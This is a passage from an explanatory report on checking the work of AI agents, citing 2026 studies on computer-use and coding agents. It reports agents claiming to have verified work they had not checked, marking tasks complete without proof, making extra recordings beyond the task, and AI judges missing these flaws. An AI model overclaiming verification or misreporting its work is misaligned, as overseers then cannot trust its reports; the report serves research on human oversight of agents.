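The final screen can hide what happened earlier. *VeriCUA* (2026), which covers checking agents that operate ordinary computer programs, describes several such cases. One agent had to make a single video recording but made three, and two AI judges still approved its work. Another gave a convincing answer recommending a park, although a map it had opened 18 steps earlier showed a closer one. Two of three AI judges missed this, and a person who saw only the final answer could not have noticed it.

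Screenshots can mislead the agent too. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave their three map tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8. It completed two without help. In the third, its browser could not display the map properly, so its screenshots did not show the effects of its changes. The agent incorrectly styled one layer and transformed the data in another. Ziegler, who knew the data, spotted the mistakes and guided the agent through the repairs.

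Even a genuine test log may not apply to the finished program, because the agent may have edited the code after the tests passed. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the to-do items that agents marked as complete after editing, 57.8% had no proof of completion between the edit and the mark.

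An agent's explicit claims to have verified its work may be more reliable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared two set-ups of a coding agent on 510 runs each, and looked for cases where the agent claimed to have verified its work but had not run a relevant check after its final change. It found 22 cases in one set-up and 32 in the other, or about 4% and 6% of runs. An AI assistant reviewed the runs, so these counts may contain errors. They also can't be compared directly with the estimates in *Soei*, which include work that the agent never claimed to have verified.

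Researchers disagree about what agents should show people instead. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, proposes fitting the evidence to the task and the user. A web designer would see the page, while someone who asked for a data-processing program might get a written summary of its steps, such as how it handled missing values. For the data-processing program, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a small sample dataset that the user can run through it. The sample seems better for a lay rater, since Virk and Liu found that business users missed serious flaws when reading accurate written explanations. But the rater may still need to know the intended rule for missing values to judge the sample's output.

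*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) suggests questioning the developer who used the agent. Reviewers could ask how a central part of the program works, how the developer checked it while it was running, or what it would do with an unusual input. They would weigh the answers separately from the test results. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether this helps. Reviewers can run the program to check the developer's prediction about an unusual input, which they can't do for the other answers.
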